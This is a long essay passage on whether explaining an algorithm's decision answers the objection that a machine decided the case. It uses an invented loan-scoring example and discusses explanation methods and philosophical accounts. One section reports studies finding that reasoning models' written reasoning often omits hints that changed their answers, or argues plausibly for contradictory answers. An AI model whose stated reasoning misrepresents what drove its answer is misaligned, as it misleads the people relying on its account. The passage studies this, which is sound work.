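# Does explaining an algorithm's decision answer the objection that a machine decided the case?

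## What are the two complaints, and what does an explanation of a machine's decision contain?

An automated decision is a decision about a person in which a computer system determines the outcome, even if a human announces it. Banks use such systems to grant and refuse loans, welfare agencies use them to stop benefits, and some courts rely on computed risk scores when they set bail. Some of these systems are a line or two of arithmetic. Others are neural networks, models made up of many interacting numbers, sometimes millions, set by training on past cases. Reading those numbers tells a person almost nothing about why a particular case was decided as it was.

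A person judged by an algorithm can complain that nobody told her why (the complaint about reasons), or that a machine judged her where a human should have (the complaint about the decider). An explanation is an account of what led the system to its result. It is clearly the right sort of response to the complaint about reasons. It is much less clear whether it helps answer the complaint about the decider, and philosophers, lawyers and psychologists disagree about this.

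Writers on new digital rights keep the two complaints separate. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *From digital rights to international human rights* lists a right to an explanation and a right to a human decision as separate items. The first is a claim to learn why a decision went as it did, and the second is a claim to have a human make or remake it. The complaint about the decider may cover several grievances. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, finds motives for the right that range from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that the right has failed on all counts. Someone who thinks machines make more mistakes and someone who finds it degrading to have a machine sort her are both complaining about the decider, but they would want quite different replies.

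### Why people run the complaints together

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, heard both complaints from 19 people in a laboratory study in a British city. Participants thought aloud about invented cases in which a computer had refused a loan, denied a promotion, priced car insurance, taken a passenger off an overbooked flight or frozen a bank account. Every case ended badly for the person in it, and every case came with an explanation except in a comparison condition. One participant, considering the promotion, found it impersonal for a machine to judge someone from data points. Another was given exact figures and still objected, "I don't know why the cut-off is like that." Someone else felt there was no "sense of negotiation", which could be either complaint, depending on whether the speaker wanted a person to question or a person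 to persuade.

Either complaint can arise without the other. An applicant refused by a clerk who gives no explanation can complain about the lack of reasons, but not about who decided. If a bank publishes its whole scoring formula and has a computer apply it, applicants can learn the reasons for a refusal but still object that a machine decided.

An applicant turned down by an opaque system faces a machine and gets no reasons. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, name two sources of this opacity. Companies and institutions may conceal how they decide, or there may be a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many dimensions and the way humans reason and interpret. A human committee can also conceal its reasons, but the mismatch comes with machine learning, and when it causes the opacity, the reasons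 are missing because a machine decided. So an applicant who says "a computer turned me down" may mean only that nobody can tell her why. If she asks for a human, she may want somebody who can answer questions, and a good explanation might satisfy her completely. Another applicant could make the same complaint and be just as unhappy after hearing the same explanation.

### An invented loan case

A decision simple enough to compute by hand helps show what an explanation can contain. The following case and its numbers are invented.

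A bank scores every applicant on two factors, annual income in thousands and the number of missed payments on record:

z = 0.5 + 0.04 × income − 0.9 × missed payments

The bank turns the score, z, into a probability of repayment, 1/(1+e^−z), and grants the loan if the probability is at least 0.80. An applicant has an income of 40 and one missed payment. Her score is 0.5 + 1.6 − 0.9 = 1.2, which gives a probability of 0.77, so the bank refuses the loan.

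Why did it refuse? There are at least three correct answers, and they are less alike than one might expect.

The bank can give the applicant its formula. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, hold that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. That seems right here, because the formula contains only two factors, two weights, a constant and a cut-off. It is an interpretable model, one a person can follow from input to result. The applicant can check the bank's arithmetic with a pocket calculator. She can also work out what would have happened to her neighbour, which neither of the other explanations lets her do.

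The bank can instead list how much each factor contributed. Each contribution has to be measured against a baseline, and a natural choice is the average applicant, who here has an income of 45 and 0.2 missed payments.

| Factor | Applicant | Average applicant | Weight | Contribution to z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 45 | 0.04 | −0.20 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.72 |

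The average applicant scores 2.12. Subtracting 0.20 and 0.72 gives this applicant's 1.2, so the list accounts for the whole gap. Lundberg and Lee's general method, SHAP, produces numbers of this kind for any model. It starts from the average prediction, reveals the applicant's factors one at a time, records how the expected prediction changes at each step, and averages those changes over every possible order. The averaging rule comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint payoff among players. For a weighted sum with independent factors, the order makes no difference, and *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves that each contribution is then the factor's weight times its distance from the mean, as calculated in the table.

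The explanation depends on the choice of comparison. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that analysts also commonly compare against a case in which every factor is zero. With that comparison, the missed payment contributes −0.90 and income contributes +1.60, so the same income that counted against the applicant now counts in her favour. Both lists are correct, but each uses a different comparison, and a bank that prints only one has chosen the comparison for her. In one of the paper's examples, a version of the method that allows for correlation gives a factor the model never uses as much credit as the factor it is correlated with.

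The remaining option is a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to differ for the result to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argued for these in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. In the invented case, a probability of 0.80 requires a score of about 1.386, and two simple changes would each have reached it. Without the missed payment, the score would have been 2.1 and the probability 0.89. An income of about 44.7 would also have been just enough, even with the missed payment.

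Anyone with access to the system can test such a statement. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, a 2020 paper on the counterfactual approach, notes that causes are easier to establish in a computer system than in nature, since one can change the input and watch the output. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) separates why the bank refused the applicant from what she can do about it, and only the counterfactual helps with the second. The same review adds that the model must stay the same until she reapplies. If the bank raises its cut-off to 0.85 after she has worked her income up to 44.7, she will be refused again, because she now needs about 53.4.

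She also can't do much about a missed payment that really happened. Wachter and colleagues admit that a single counterfactual may rest on correct data the person cannot change, and they recommend giving several. The contributions and the counterfactuals also leave rather different impressions, both of them true. She would conclude from the table that the missed payment was why she was refused and that income hardly mattered, but from the income counterfactual that her income was 4,700 too low.

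### What none of the three contains

None of this would help the participant who could not see why the cut-off lay where it did. The formula contains the number 0.80, but not the bank's reasons for choosing it or for giving one missed payment as much weight as 22,500 of income (0.9 divided by 0.04). To learn those reasons, the applicant needs a justification, an account of why the result is right or lawful. The bank might point to the losses it can bear and to its past borrowers, among whom people with a missed payment defaulted more often.

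A justification can be good even if it played no part in the decision. Suppose the bank wrote that it refused the loan because the applicant had recently changed jobs. That might be a reasonable ground for caution, but job changes are not part of the formula. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (Lobet and Chiaromonte, 2026) calls an explanation aligned when it directly constructs the prediction rather than rationalising it afterwards. If we extend the term to decisions about people, an explanation is aligned when the justification offered is also what produced the decision. The loan formula makes it easy for the bank to give such an explanation. It can write that a missed payment lowered the score by 0.9 because borrowers who miss payments default more often, which states both what the system did and why the bank thinks it right.

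It is often technically impossible to make the two coincide, and why it should matter morally that they coincide is a separate argument.

### When the model is a neural network

If the bank replaced the formula with a large neural network that takes in several hundred facts about each applicant, it could still print out the model, but the printout would be a list of millions of numbers. Wachter and colleagues say it is extremely challenging to convey such a state to a layperson in a way that lets her reason about the system's behaviour. The bank can instead offer the applicant a post hoc explanation, an account someone produces after the fact for a model that nobody can follow directly. Each of the three explanations of the loan refusal has a post hoc version.

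She gets an approximation instead of the formula. LIME, one widely used method, varies the applicant's details slightly, records how the network's output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. This sum describes a different model from the network, though it may look just like the loan formula. The model resembles the network near this applicant but, as Wachter and colleagues warn, may be arbitrarily bad for other inputs.

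Income's contribution also can't be calculated by multiplying a weight, because the network has no single weight for income. Methods like SHAP instead estimate contributions by querying the network many times. Lobet and Chiaromonte object that when factors are correlated, several different lists of contributions can fit the same behaviour equally well, and at most one of them matches how the model works. They also doubt that most networks contain any such list.

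Counterfactuals survive best. Wachter and colleagues search for an altered applicant x′ by minimising

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model, y′ the result the applicant wanted and d the distance between her real details x and the altered ones. They raise λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′. Once the search has found a case, the bank can run the network on it and confirm that the answer flips, so the statement is true of the network itself. The weak spot is d. Somebody has to decide how many missed payments are as "far" as a thousand of income. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by that factor's typical spread (its median absolute deviation), as a first choice to refine for the task. In the invented loan case it fails immediately: with 0.2 missed payments on average, at least four applicants in five have none, the typical spread is zero, and one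 cannot divide by it. The bank would have to pick some other scale and with it, quietly, which advice the applicant receives. Work on credit decisions ran into another problem. According to *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018), the search often proposes changing a large number of factors at once, which is hard to understand, and the model remains a black box throughout.

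Some researchers have tried to build networks that need no after-the-fact explanation. In Lobet and Chiaromonte's design, the final step is a weighted sum of factors a person can understand, as in the loan formula, but a network chooses new weights for each case. They report good results on images. The design would partly help a loan applicant. She could see that the system gave her income a weight of 0.04 and her missed payment a weight of −0.9. But if her neighbour's missed payment had a weight of −0.3, the reason for the difference would be hidden inside the network. Lobet and Chiaromonte acknowledge that their design moves the black box to the weights.

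### How faithful is the account?

A stand-in may represent the model well or badly. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can easily have one quality without the other. If a stand-in makes its own predictions, its fidelity is the share of cases in which it gives the same answer as the model.

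A stand-in with high fidelity can still give some people a wrong explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, considers a stand-in that agrees with the original 90% of the time. It is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody receiving an explanation knows whether she is that person. Rudin argues that even perfect fidelity would not make the stand-in a better explanation of the original, because one could then discard the original and use the stand-in.

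Rudin's more damaging point is that a stand-in can match a model's results without using the same grounds. She imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data she has worked with, so a stand-in that uses race could reproduce the predictions fairly well. It would then explain a man's predicted arrest by his being black, even though the original model doesn't use race. Rudin thinks something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica studied COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. She doesn't claim to know that it doesn't, only that the fitted model could not settle the question. The same could happen in the loan case. If missed payments cluster in one postcode,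 a stand-in built on postcodes might match most of the bank's refusals, and an applicant would blame her refusal on where she lives, though the bank's formula never included it.

The person being judged is badly placed to notice any of this. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot assess an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not have needed it. They assess its plausibility instead. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found that when language models write explanations in prose, the more plausible ones also tend to be more faithful. This is mildly encouraging, but another language model scored the plausibility, and the paper urges caution because the sample was small. An applicant who finds her letter convincing has therefore learned rather little about the bank's model.

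Jacovi and Goldberg consider strict faithfulness practically unattainable because any approximation loses information. They want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead, and to judge whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular task or region of cases. Rudin would have the bank replace the network with an interpretable model. She argues that accuracy doesn't generally require opacity when the data are structured and the factors meaningful. Her best example is a model of three rules, using only age and number of past crimes, that predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS with its 130 or more factors. Loan applications are structured data of this kind. If she is right about them, a bank that can offer only a post hoc explanation is limited by its own choice of model. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that someone has to verify any claim that a model is "inherently interpretable".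 This is easy for a two-factor formula, but researchers have made the claim for methods that later proved doubtful.

### The clerk and the machine

The formula also makes a clean test possible. Suppose two branches of the bank use it. In one, a clerk works out the applicant's 1.2 and 0.77 on paper, sees that 0.77 is below 0.80 and posts a refusal letter containing the formula and the two counterfactuals. In the other, a computer does the same calculation and posts the same letter. Both branches apply the same rule, reach the same result and give the same completely faithful explanation. If a complaint remains only against the computer's decision, the explanation has not removed it.

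The test shows that many complaints about machines are complaints about the rule being applied. In the remark that gave Binns and colleagues' paper its title, a participant said the system was reducing a human being to a percentage. The participant was objecting to a forecast of one man's success based on statistics about other people. The clerk's sum relies on other people's records in the same way, so the objection, whatever its merits, is to the rule and would be just as strong without a computer. The same is true of objections to a cut-off that looks arbitrary. But the complaint "It's impersonal when a machine does it" no longer applies at the clerk's branch, or at least anyone who still makes it there has to describe the problem another way.

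One might object that the comparison is rigged, because real clerks are not like this. A real clerk might notice that the missed payment was the bank's own error, or take pity, or telephone. The test holds fixed what the clerk did and leaves open what she could have done. That seems to me the wrong place to

stop, a defender of human deciders might reply, because what the clerk could have done is the whole reason for wanting her. Fair enough. But then the defender has named something an explanation does not supply, and the complaint about the decider has survived the test with some definite content. If the bank forbids its clerks any departure from the formula, the defender has to find something else to value in them, or give the complaint up.

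The test shows only whether the complaint was about a missing explanation. A complaint that survives it may still be a bad one, since people might go on resenting the computer's letter out of habit or prejudice. The test also depends on the formula being simple. No clerk could work through a large neural network by hand, and the machine's letter would then rest on a post hoc explanation that might not reflect how the network reached its decision. Any remaining unease might just be the complaint about reasons again.

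### How much of the decision the machine makes

The second branch shows full automation, in which the computer calculates the score, refuses the loan and posts the letter without any employee seeing the file. Many systems give people a larger role. A bank can use the score as advice, in which case a loan officer sees the 0.77 with the rest of the file and may lend anyway. It can also let the computer refuse but add human review, in which an employee checks the result. Review can happen before the refusal takes effect, though applicants mostly think of it as a later appeal to someone with the power to reverse the outcome.

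These arrangements are distinct on paper but hard to tell apart in practice. A loan officer who signs whatever the score dictates is only passing on an automated decision, even though her name is on the letter. *Response to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation Proposals* (2020) warns that organisations may appoint a "token human" to escape rules on solely automated decisions, and that reviewers who start out conscientious can gradually come to defer to the system. Lawyers call a decision solely automated when no human has a real part in it, and the law determines how real that part must be.

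An officer who does have a real part in the decision needs the explanation as much as the applicant does. Rudin's example is again COMPAS, which leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to add that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know it is missing. Similarly, suppose a loan applicant has a better-paid job starting next month. If the officer has seen the formula, she knows that it covers only current income and missed payments, so she can give the new job whatever weight she thinks it deserves. She cannot tell whether the system has already counted the job if all she has seen is "0.77".

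## What does an explanation give the person judged, and can a machine's explanation give it?

The loan officer wanted the formula because she still had a decision to make. The applicant reads an explanation after the bank has refused her, when it is less obvious how it helps her. Philosophers who defend a right to an explanation disagree about what the benefit is, and so about whether a good explanation of a machine's decision can give the applicant everything she has a claim to.

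### Acting for oneself

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) begins with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which Josef K. is arrested, called to hearings and executed without ever learning the charge. He cannot follow rules he does not know, or appeal against a verdict he does not understand. Vredenburgh's real-life parallel is IMPACT, a complex, proprietary model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to score schoolteachers. Officials used the scores in deciding whom to fire, but the teachers could find nobody to explain the scores to them. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how anyone could justify evaluating people by a measure they could not explain.

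K. and the teachers lack what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, which is a cluster of abilities to influence the rules one lives under, plan one's conduct to meet them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. For Vredenburgh, it matters most in hierarchies that people cannot realistically avoid, including courts, welfare offices, and private institutions that distribute important goods. She takes a right to be a constraint on the powerful that is necessary to protect a weighty and widespread interest and imposes a tolerable burden.

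Planning and accountability call for different explanations. To plan, the loan applicant needs to know the rule and what generally causes the outcome it rewards, in this case repayment. To hold the bank to account, she needs to know the rule and the main reasons for it. Vredenburgh does not ask for the causal history of the individual refusal. The counterfactual letter, which gives the 4,700 shortfall in the applicant's income, describes the bank's model. But Vredenburgh would rather applicants learned what makes people good borrowers, partly so that they don't waste effort improving a proxy.

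A machine's decision can come with all of this. Vredenburgh says her argument does not depend on any complaint unique to algorithms, since bureaucracies can be opaque in much the same way, and K.'s tormentors were human officials. A bank that publishes its formula and its reasons has given the applicant the information she needs, but she also needs help using it. When Indiana automated its welfare eligibility process, claimants received notices of "failure to cooperate". A state senator, Vi Simpson, complained that they could no longer call a caseworker to find out which paper or signature was missing. Vredenburgh therefore wants free experts and advocates for people facing such institutions. But where a decision distributes a benefit and no single refusal is very serious, she allows that the expert could be an AI system that answers questions, with human labour saved for appeals.

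Complex systems pose a problem for her account, because an explanation simple enough to use may be untrue, and one tailored to each person may cost too much. Vredenburgh answers that people need only the high-level rules. Her example is the Australian government's automated search for welfare overpayments, which spread each claimant's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned 26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned 1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when she properly claimed benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debts without knowing exactly how the system had handled their case.

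That worked because the fault lay in the general rule. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, imagine a court system that treats anyone named Aloysius as extremely likely to reoffend. Hardly anyone has the name, so a summary of the system's general rules would leave this out and be useless to Aloysius, though accurate for almost everybody else. Vredenburgh has a partial reply, because she would forbid opaque procedures where the stakes are high, the decision distributes harms or entitlements, and people have no chance to learn how to conform to the rules. For benefits, she accepts more abstract explanations as long as everyone is equally able to use them.

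### Trusting the company

A different argument starts from consent. Kim and Routledge (2022), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, discuss David and Jamie Hansson, a couple who applied for the Apple Card in 2019. David's credit limit was twenty times Jamie's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. A customer service representative blamed the algorithm.

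People consent to a company's use of their data on the basis of some explanation of what the company will do with it. With machine learning, that explanation is bound to be incomplete, because the company cannot foresee every use or inference. Kim and Routledge conclude that customers have to trust the company about the rest, and that they can reasonably do so only if the company shows, by being ready to explain afterwards, that it will answer for what happens. They derive two rights from this. Someone the system has harmed or wronged can demand a remedial explanation, which identifies who must put things right and forms part of any genuine apology. Everyone whose data the company uses can demand an updating explanation, because customers should adjust their trust to the evidence and need to know when to withdraw it.

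Kim and Routledge also show what such an explanation might contain when the model is a weighted sum, like the loan formula. A generic explanation lists the factors with the largest weights after all the factors are put on a common scale. A specific explanation lists the factors that contributed most to the applicant's own result, as the earlier table does, so it can include a factor of moderate weight on which she is unusual.

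This argument is about trust in the company. Jamie Hansson does not have to trust the algorithm, and if the card's issuer explains the result and accepts responsibility for it, the argument does not require a human to have set her limit. But Kim and Routledge accept that a right to an explanation loses much of its basis wherever consent is unnecessary, which limits the argument's scope. A defendant awaiting bail, for example, never agreed to terms of service. That defendant arguably needs an explanation more than any cardholder does, but the right to one must rest on something other than consent.

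### What decision-makers owe

A judge who decides bail by tossing a coin, and admits it, has given the defendant a complete and faithful explanation but has still wronged him. Grant and colleagues use this case to argue that decision-makers mainly owe people due consideration, not disclosure. Due consideration means using a procedure that responds properly to the claims people have on how others make decisions about them.

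This means the decision-maker needs the explanation. A bank has to know which rules its system follows to tell whether it is treating applicants properly, even if it never writes to any of them. Grant and colleagues describe a résumé-screening tool that learned to favour applicants named Jared, and an Amazon system that marked down résumés containing the word "women's". An employer has to see such rules to remove them. Accuracy on average is not enough either. Grant and colleagues imagine a defendant with a long criminal record whose neurologist testifies that a brain tumour, since removed, caused his crimes. A risk score that leaves out such testimony will rate him as dangerous, even if it is accurate across thousands of cases, and a judge who ignored the neurologist would be treating him unfairly.

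Grant and colleagues think interpretable models will often be the best way to establish the facts about people, better than opaque systems and sometimes better than human experts, whose own reasoning can be biased and hard to inspect. But they argue that some decisions also carry a duty no machine can fulfill, because they call for a full moral agent who considers the person's claims and takes responsibility for the result. In their thought experiment, a court replaces each juror with a computer model that applies that juror's rules of inference and decision and always reaches the verdict the juror would have reached. This repeats the comparison of the bank's clerk and computer with higher stakes. They find the substitution objectionable even if the defendant can read everything about how the models "deliberated".

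For decisions of that kind, even a perfect explanation doesn't give the person everything they are owed. Grant and colleagues call this a strong but not decisive reason against using the machine, and the advantages of juror models might outweigh it in some circumstances. The intuition is also most persuasive in a criminal trial. They extend the duty to financial advisers and political representatives, but more argument is needed to show that a bank owes the same duty to someone who wants a car loan.

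### Showing who had the right to decide

The accounts so far concern what the person judged can claim, but Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, thinks explanations are owed mainly to the political community. He asks three questions about any power that some people hold over others: whether they use it for justified ends, whether they use it in the right way, and whether they are the right people to use it. A wise decision settles only the first question. Citizens need explanations to settle the other two, because they cannot limit, correct or withdraw a power whose workings they cannot see.

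Lazar illustrates authority with a town that wants 100 special litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up litter you did not drop. Lazar argues that if nobody can establish that the stranger is a constable, the town has failed to give him authority. The same difficulty arises when governments hire subcontractors to turn laws into software, since the subcontractors have no right to change the law as they do so. To show authority, an explanation of a computed decision must therefore include an audit trail that runs from the decision, through each person or body that authorised it, back to the public.

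A machine's decision could come with such a trail. Lazar does not require citizens to understand every detail of a model. He wants procedural explanations, which cover the rules applied, the evidence used, how like cases were treated and who was responsible, and he believes these are technically possible. But explanation is necessary but not sufficient for legitimate power. A flawless audit trail might show that the person responsible was a contractor whom nobody authorised, and the explanation would then confirm the complaint about the decider.

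One objection to requiring explanations is that people would choose a medical treatment that no one can explain over one that is understood but works less well. Lazar replies that the same reasoning would excuse a benevolent dictator. He adds that medicine is special because doctors can test treatments in trials, patients usually have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same outcome. By contrast, a judge who detains a defendant based on a risk score never finds out what the defendant would have done if released.

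Lazar allows that an individual subject to a substantively justified decision may often have no valid complaint of her own, even if the decision-maker lacked authority, because the wrong is done to the public. His argument also applies most strongly to power that governs, so it fits a welfare agency or a large online platform better than one bank among many.

### Cause and justification

Suppose the bank's only explanation to the applicant is "one missed payment". This correctly identifies what lowered her score, but she can't learn from it why a missed payment should count, or whether one missed during a hospital stay is evidence of anything.

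Vredenburgh argues that it is hard to contest a decision when you know only what caused it. Some employers reject applicants because of their credit scores, which they treat as a sign of trustworthiness. An applicant who learns only that her credit score was the reason is unlikely to guess that the employer was using it to judge her trustworthiness, let alone that it is a doubtful guide to how people behave at work. In another of Vredenburgh's cases, Kyle Behm, a jobseeker with bipolar disorder, learned from a friend that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh doubts that most people would have got that far with so little information.

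A justification that leaves out the cause of the decision is no better. If the bank tells the applicant that it refused her for changing jobs, a fact the formula ignores, she may try to prove that the new job is safer than the old one. The refusal will stand, because her job change played no part in it. Aligned explanations matter in practice because a person can argue effectively only against the reasons that decided her case. Lazar gives a further reason for them. He wants the powerful to reach correct decisions for the right reasons, since someone who got the right result by accident has no assurance that she will get it next time.

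Vredenburgh is less demanding and thinks an explanation usually needs to give only the rule and the reasons for it, not the private motives behind a particular decision. Employment discrimination law in the United States works partly in this way because motives are hard to prove. An employer must justify its practice if its hiring shows a troubling statistical pattern. Her view seems right where officials follow a published rule. It offers less protection where the published rule is a simplified stand-in for a neural network, because the bank could defend the published rule well even though it did not decide the case.

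A decision can also be harder to justify when it depends on more factors. With two factors, the bank's managers can defend each weight by pointing to past borrowers, but with several hundred, combined in ways nobody has examined, they may only be able to say that including each one improved the predictions. That would give the applicant a reason to trust the system as a whole, but not a reason why her own missed payment should count against her.

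### Whether having to give reasons restrains a machine

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, identify four functions of reason-giving in law. It improves the decision, helps the person judged to challenge it, respects the people on both sides as autonomous agents, and strengthens the decision-maker's authority. Reason-giving improves decisions by affecting how officials think. An official who knows she will have to explain herself slows down, worries about colleagues and appeals, and leans towards results she can defend. A prediction program, by contrast, calculates the score, and a second procedure describes the calculation to the applicant, so requiring the description doesn't change the score.

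Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that explanations of machine decisions largely fail at the first three functions and succeed at the fourth. That success is alarming because the explanations make the decision more acceptable without making it better. In one experiment they cite, people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification.

They acknowledge that a duty to explain might still affect the people around a model, though they expect the effect to be weak. There is some evidence that it is stronger than that. American law requires lenders who deny credit to tell applicants which features of their application mattered most, and Grant and colleagues report that lenders typically use interpretable models. The duty seems to have influenced which models lenders chose, although it never made a model more careful. If the bank has to print its cut-off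 of 0.80 in every refusal, its managers have a motive to pick one they can defend. But this restrains them only once, when they design the system. The individual case no longer gets the second look that happens when an official drafting a refusal finds she cannot write a convincing reason and changes her mind.

A decision-maker can also be restrained without having to give reasons. Jurors give none, and Wasserman Rozen and colleagues explain that the law relies on their deliberations instead. Testing a model on thousands of cases, which nobody can do with a judge, could restrain it in a similar way.

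### When a language model writes the reasons

Their argument also assumes that the explanation comes after the decision and doesn't affect it. That is true of a credit score, but less clearly true of language models, many of which write out their reasoning before they answer. The text a model has already written becomes part of the input for the rest, so asking for reasons can change the result. If the written reasoning really determined the answer, it would be something like the clerk's draft letter.

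Research finds that a model's written reasoning often does not match what influenced its answer. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues could cite only work from 2023, which had found that step-by-step reasoning could systematically misrepresent why a model gave its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested models built to reason at length. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. In the cases where the hint changed the model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

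Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", with nothing planted in the prompts. They looked for models that systematically gave the same answer to both, with a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o-mini showed this pattern in 13% of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed it in 0.04% when allowed to reason at length.

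The two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are compatible, because a model that rarely contradicts itself can still leave out something that influenced its answer. Both studies used models that newer ones have replaced, and neither involved decisions about people, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a lender's system would mislead an applicant today. The method is more instructive than the numbers. Chen and colleagues caught the omissions by asking the same question twice and changing one thing. An applicant with a single well-written refusal letter cannot do that, although a regulator with access to the system could.

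### Robbins's dilemma

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, doubts that an explanation would help even if it were faithful and a competent person read it. He takes the purpose of explaining an algorithm's decision to be letting a human accept, disregard, challenge or overrule it, which requires her to tell acceptable considerations from unacceptable ones. If we can already list the acceptable considerations, we can program them directly and hardly need machine learning; otherwise, we have nothing to check the explanation against. He concludes that requiring machine learning to be explicable makes it redundant.

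The loan formula shows a gap in the first half of Robbins's argument. The bank may know that income and missed payments are acceptable considerations without knowing how much each should count. It can learn the weights 0.04 and −0.9 from data on past borrowers, and the result is still a model that anyone can follow. Rudin's three-rule model for predicting rearrest also came from data. Robbins aims his argument at opaque methods such as deep learning, so he could welcome models like these two, but then the first half of his argument makes only the opacity redundant, not the learning.

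The second half assumes that checking requires a list drawn up beforehand, but people often recognise a bad reason when they see one. Nobody designing a résumé filter would think to prohibit "is named Jared", yet anyone shown that rule would reject it. Grant and colleagues similarly think that designers often cannot fully anticipate moral claims. If they are right, nobody can write the complete list for old-fashioned programs either, and there is good reason to inspect what a system actually does.

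But people can't always recognize whether a reason is a good one, and when they can't, Robbins seems to me to be right. Jared is an easy case. If the explanation is that the applicant shops at certain stores late in the month, has moved twice and uses an old telephone, most readers would not know whether this was a sensible sign of financial strain or a proxy for race. Even if that explanation is faithful, it gives a reviewer nothing definite to accept or overrule.

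Robbins draws a practical conclusion that still holds after these replies. Whether a decision needs an explanation depends on how it affects people, not on whether a person or a machine made it. Refusing a loan needs one, so a bank should not use an opaque system to refuse loans, but it may use a program if people wrote in the considerations it applies. On this view, the applicant can insist on a decision that somebody can explain, but the need for explanation alone does not entitle her to have a human make it.

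### When nobody can change the result

Suppose the applicant never missed a payment, but the bank recorded one by mistake. The letter with the formula lets her find the error in a minute and confirm that it lost her the loan. If the bank has no procedure for correcting the record, knowing exactly how it wronged her does not bring her any closer to getting the loan.

Vredenburgh concedes that people who are refused state benefits cannot use an explanation to overturn the refusal unless there is an appeals process. But an appeals process is of little use to people who cannot tell whether they have grounds to appeal. She therefore treats the right to an explanation as part of a package of rights that support each other.

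An explanation can be useful even when the decision cannot be appealed. The applicant can take her case to another bank, a journalist or a regulator. She can also stop giving the bank her data, an exit that Kim and Routledge want updating explanations to make possible. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues observe that a supreme court, whose decisions cannot be appealed, still respects the losing party by giving reasons, because they give her something definite to criticise in public. But all of these uses depend on somebody else eventually listening, and a person who has lost her benefits may not be able to wait.

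Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, therefore argue for a separate individual right to contest such decisions, modelled on due process, the legal tradition of notice and a fair hearing. They classify ways of providing this right by whether the law sets precise rules or looser standards, and by whether it guarantees only a procedure or also substantive rights. The second difference is crucial for the loan applicant. If she had only a procedure, she could complain and get an answer within a month, but the answer could be the same letter again. A substantive right would specify what makes a refusal wrong, such as a false entry in the record, and require the bank to reverse a wrong refusal.

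Contesting a decision does not always require a human, either. To correct the wrongly recorded missed payment, the bank only has to verify the record and run the formula again, and a computer could do both. But if the entry is accurate and the applicant argues that a payment missed in hospital should not count, running the formula again will still return 0.77, because it does not take hospital stays into account. Only someone with the power to depart from the rule or change it can act on her argument.

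## Is a person wronged by being judged by a machine, even with full reasons?

Suppose the bank gives the applicant a full and accurate explanation, including the formula and its reasons for each weight and for the cut-off of 0.80, and promptly corrects any false entry. A computer has still refused her without any employee seeing her file. Has the bank wronged her by leaving the decision to the computer?

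Huq (2020) notes in *A Right to a Human Decision* that no jurisdiction has precisely defined the right to have a human decide, so the law offers no settled list of the wrongs such a right would prevent. Legal scholars and philosophers have suggested that the machine treats the applicant as an object, misses what is peculiar to her case, cannot hear her side, or could never be in her position. We can test these suggestions by imagining a clerk who works through the same formula on paper. If the clerk wrongs the applicant in the same way, the wrong does not come from the use of a computer.

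### Treating a person as an object

In Europe the objection often takes the form of an appeal to dignity. Jones (2017), in *The right to a human in the loop*, examines the role of dignity in data protection law on automated decisions and looks for the historical roots of present disputes. German constitutional lawyers use a test known as the object formula, which forbids anyone to reduce a person to a mere object for achieving other people's goals. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, apply it to algorithms. In its strongest form, the argument runs:

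1. Every person has an intrinsic moral worth, so nobody may treat her as a mere object.
2. An automated decision usually rests on numbers drawn from data about groups of other people, and takes no account of her own qualities and situation.
3. To decide about someone in that way is to treat her as a mere object.
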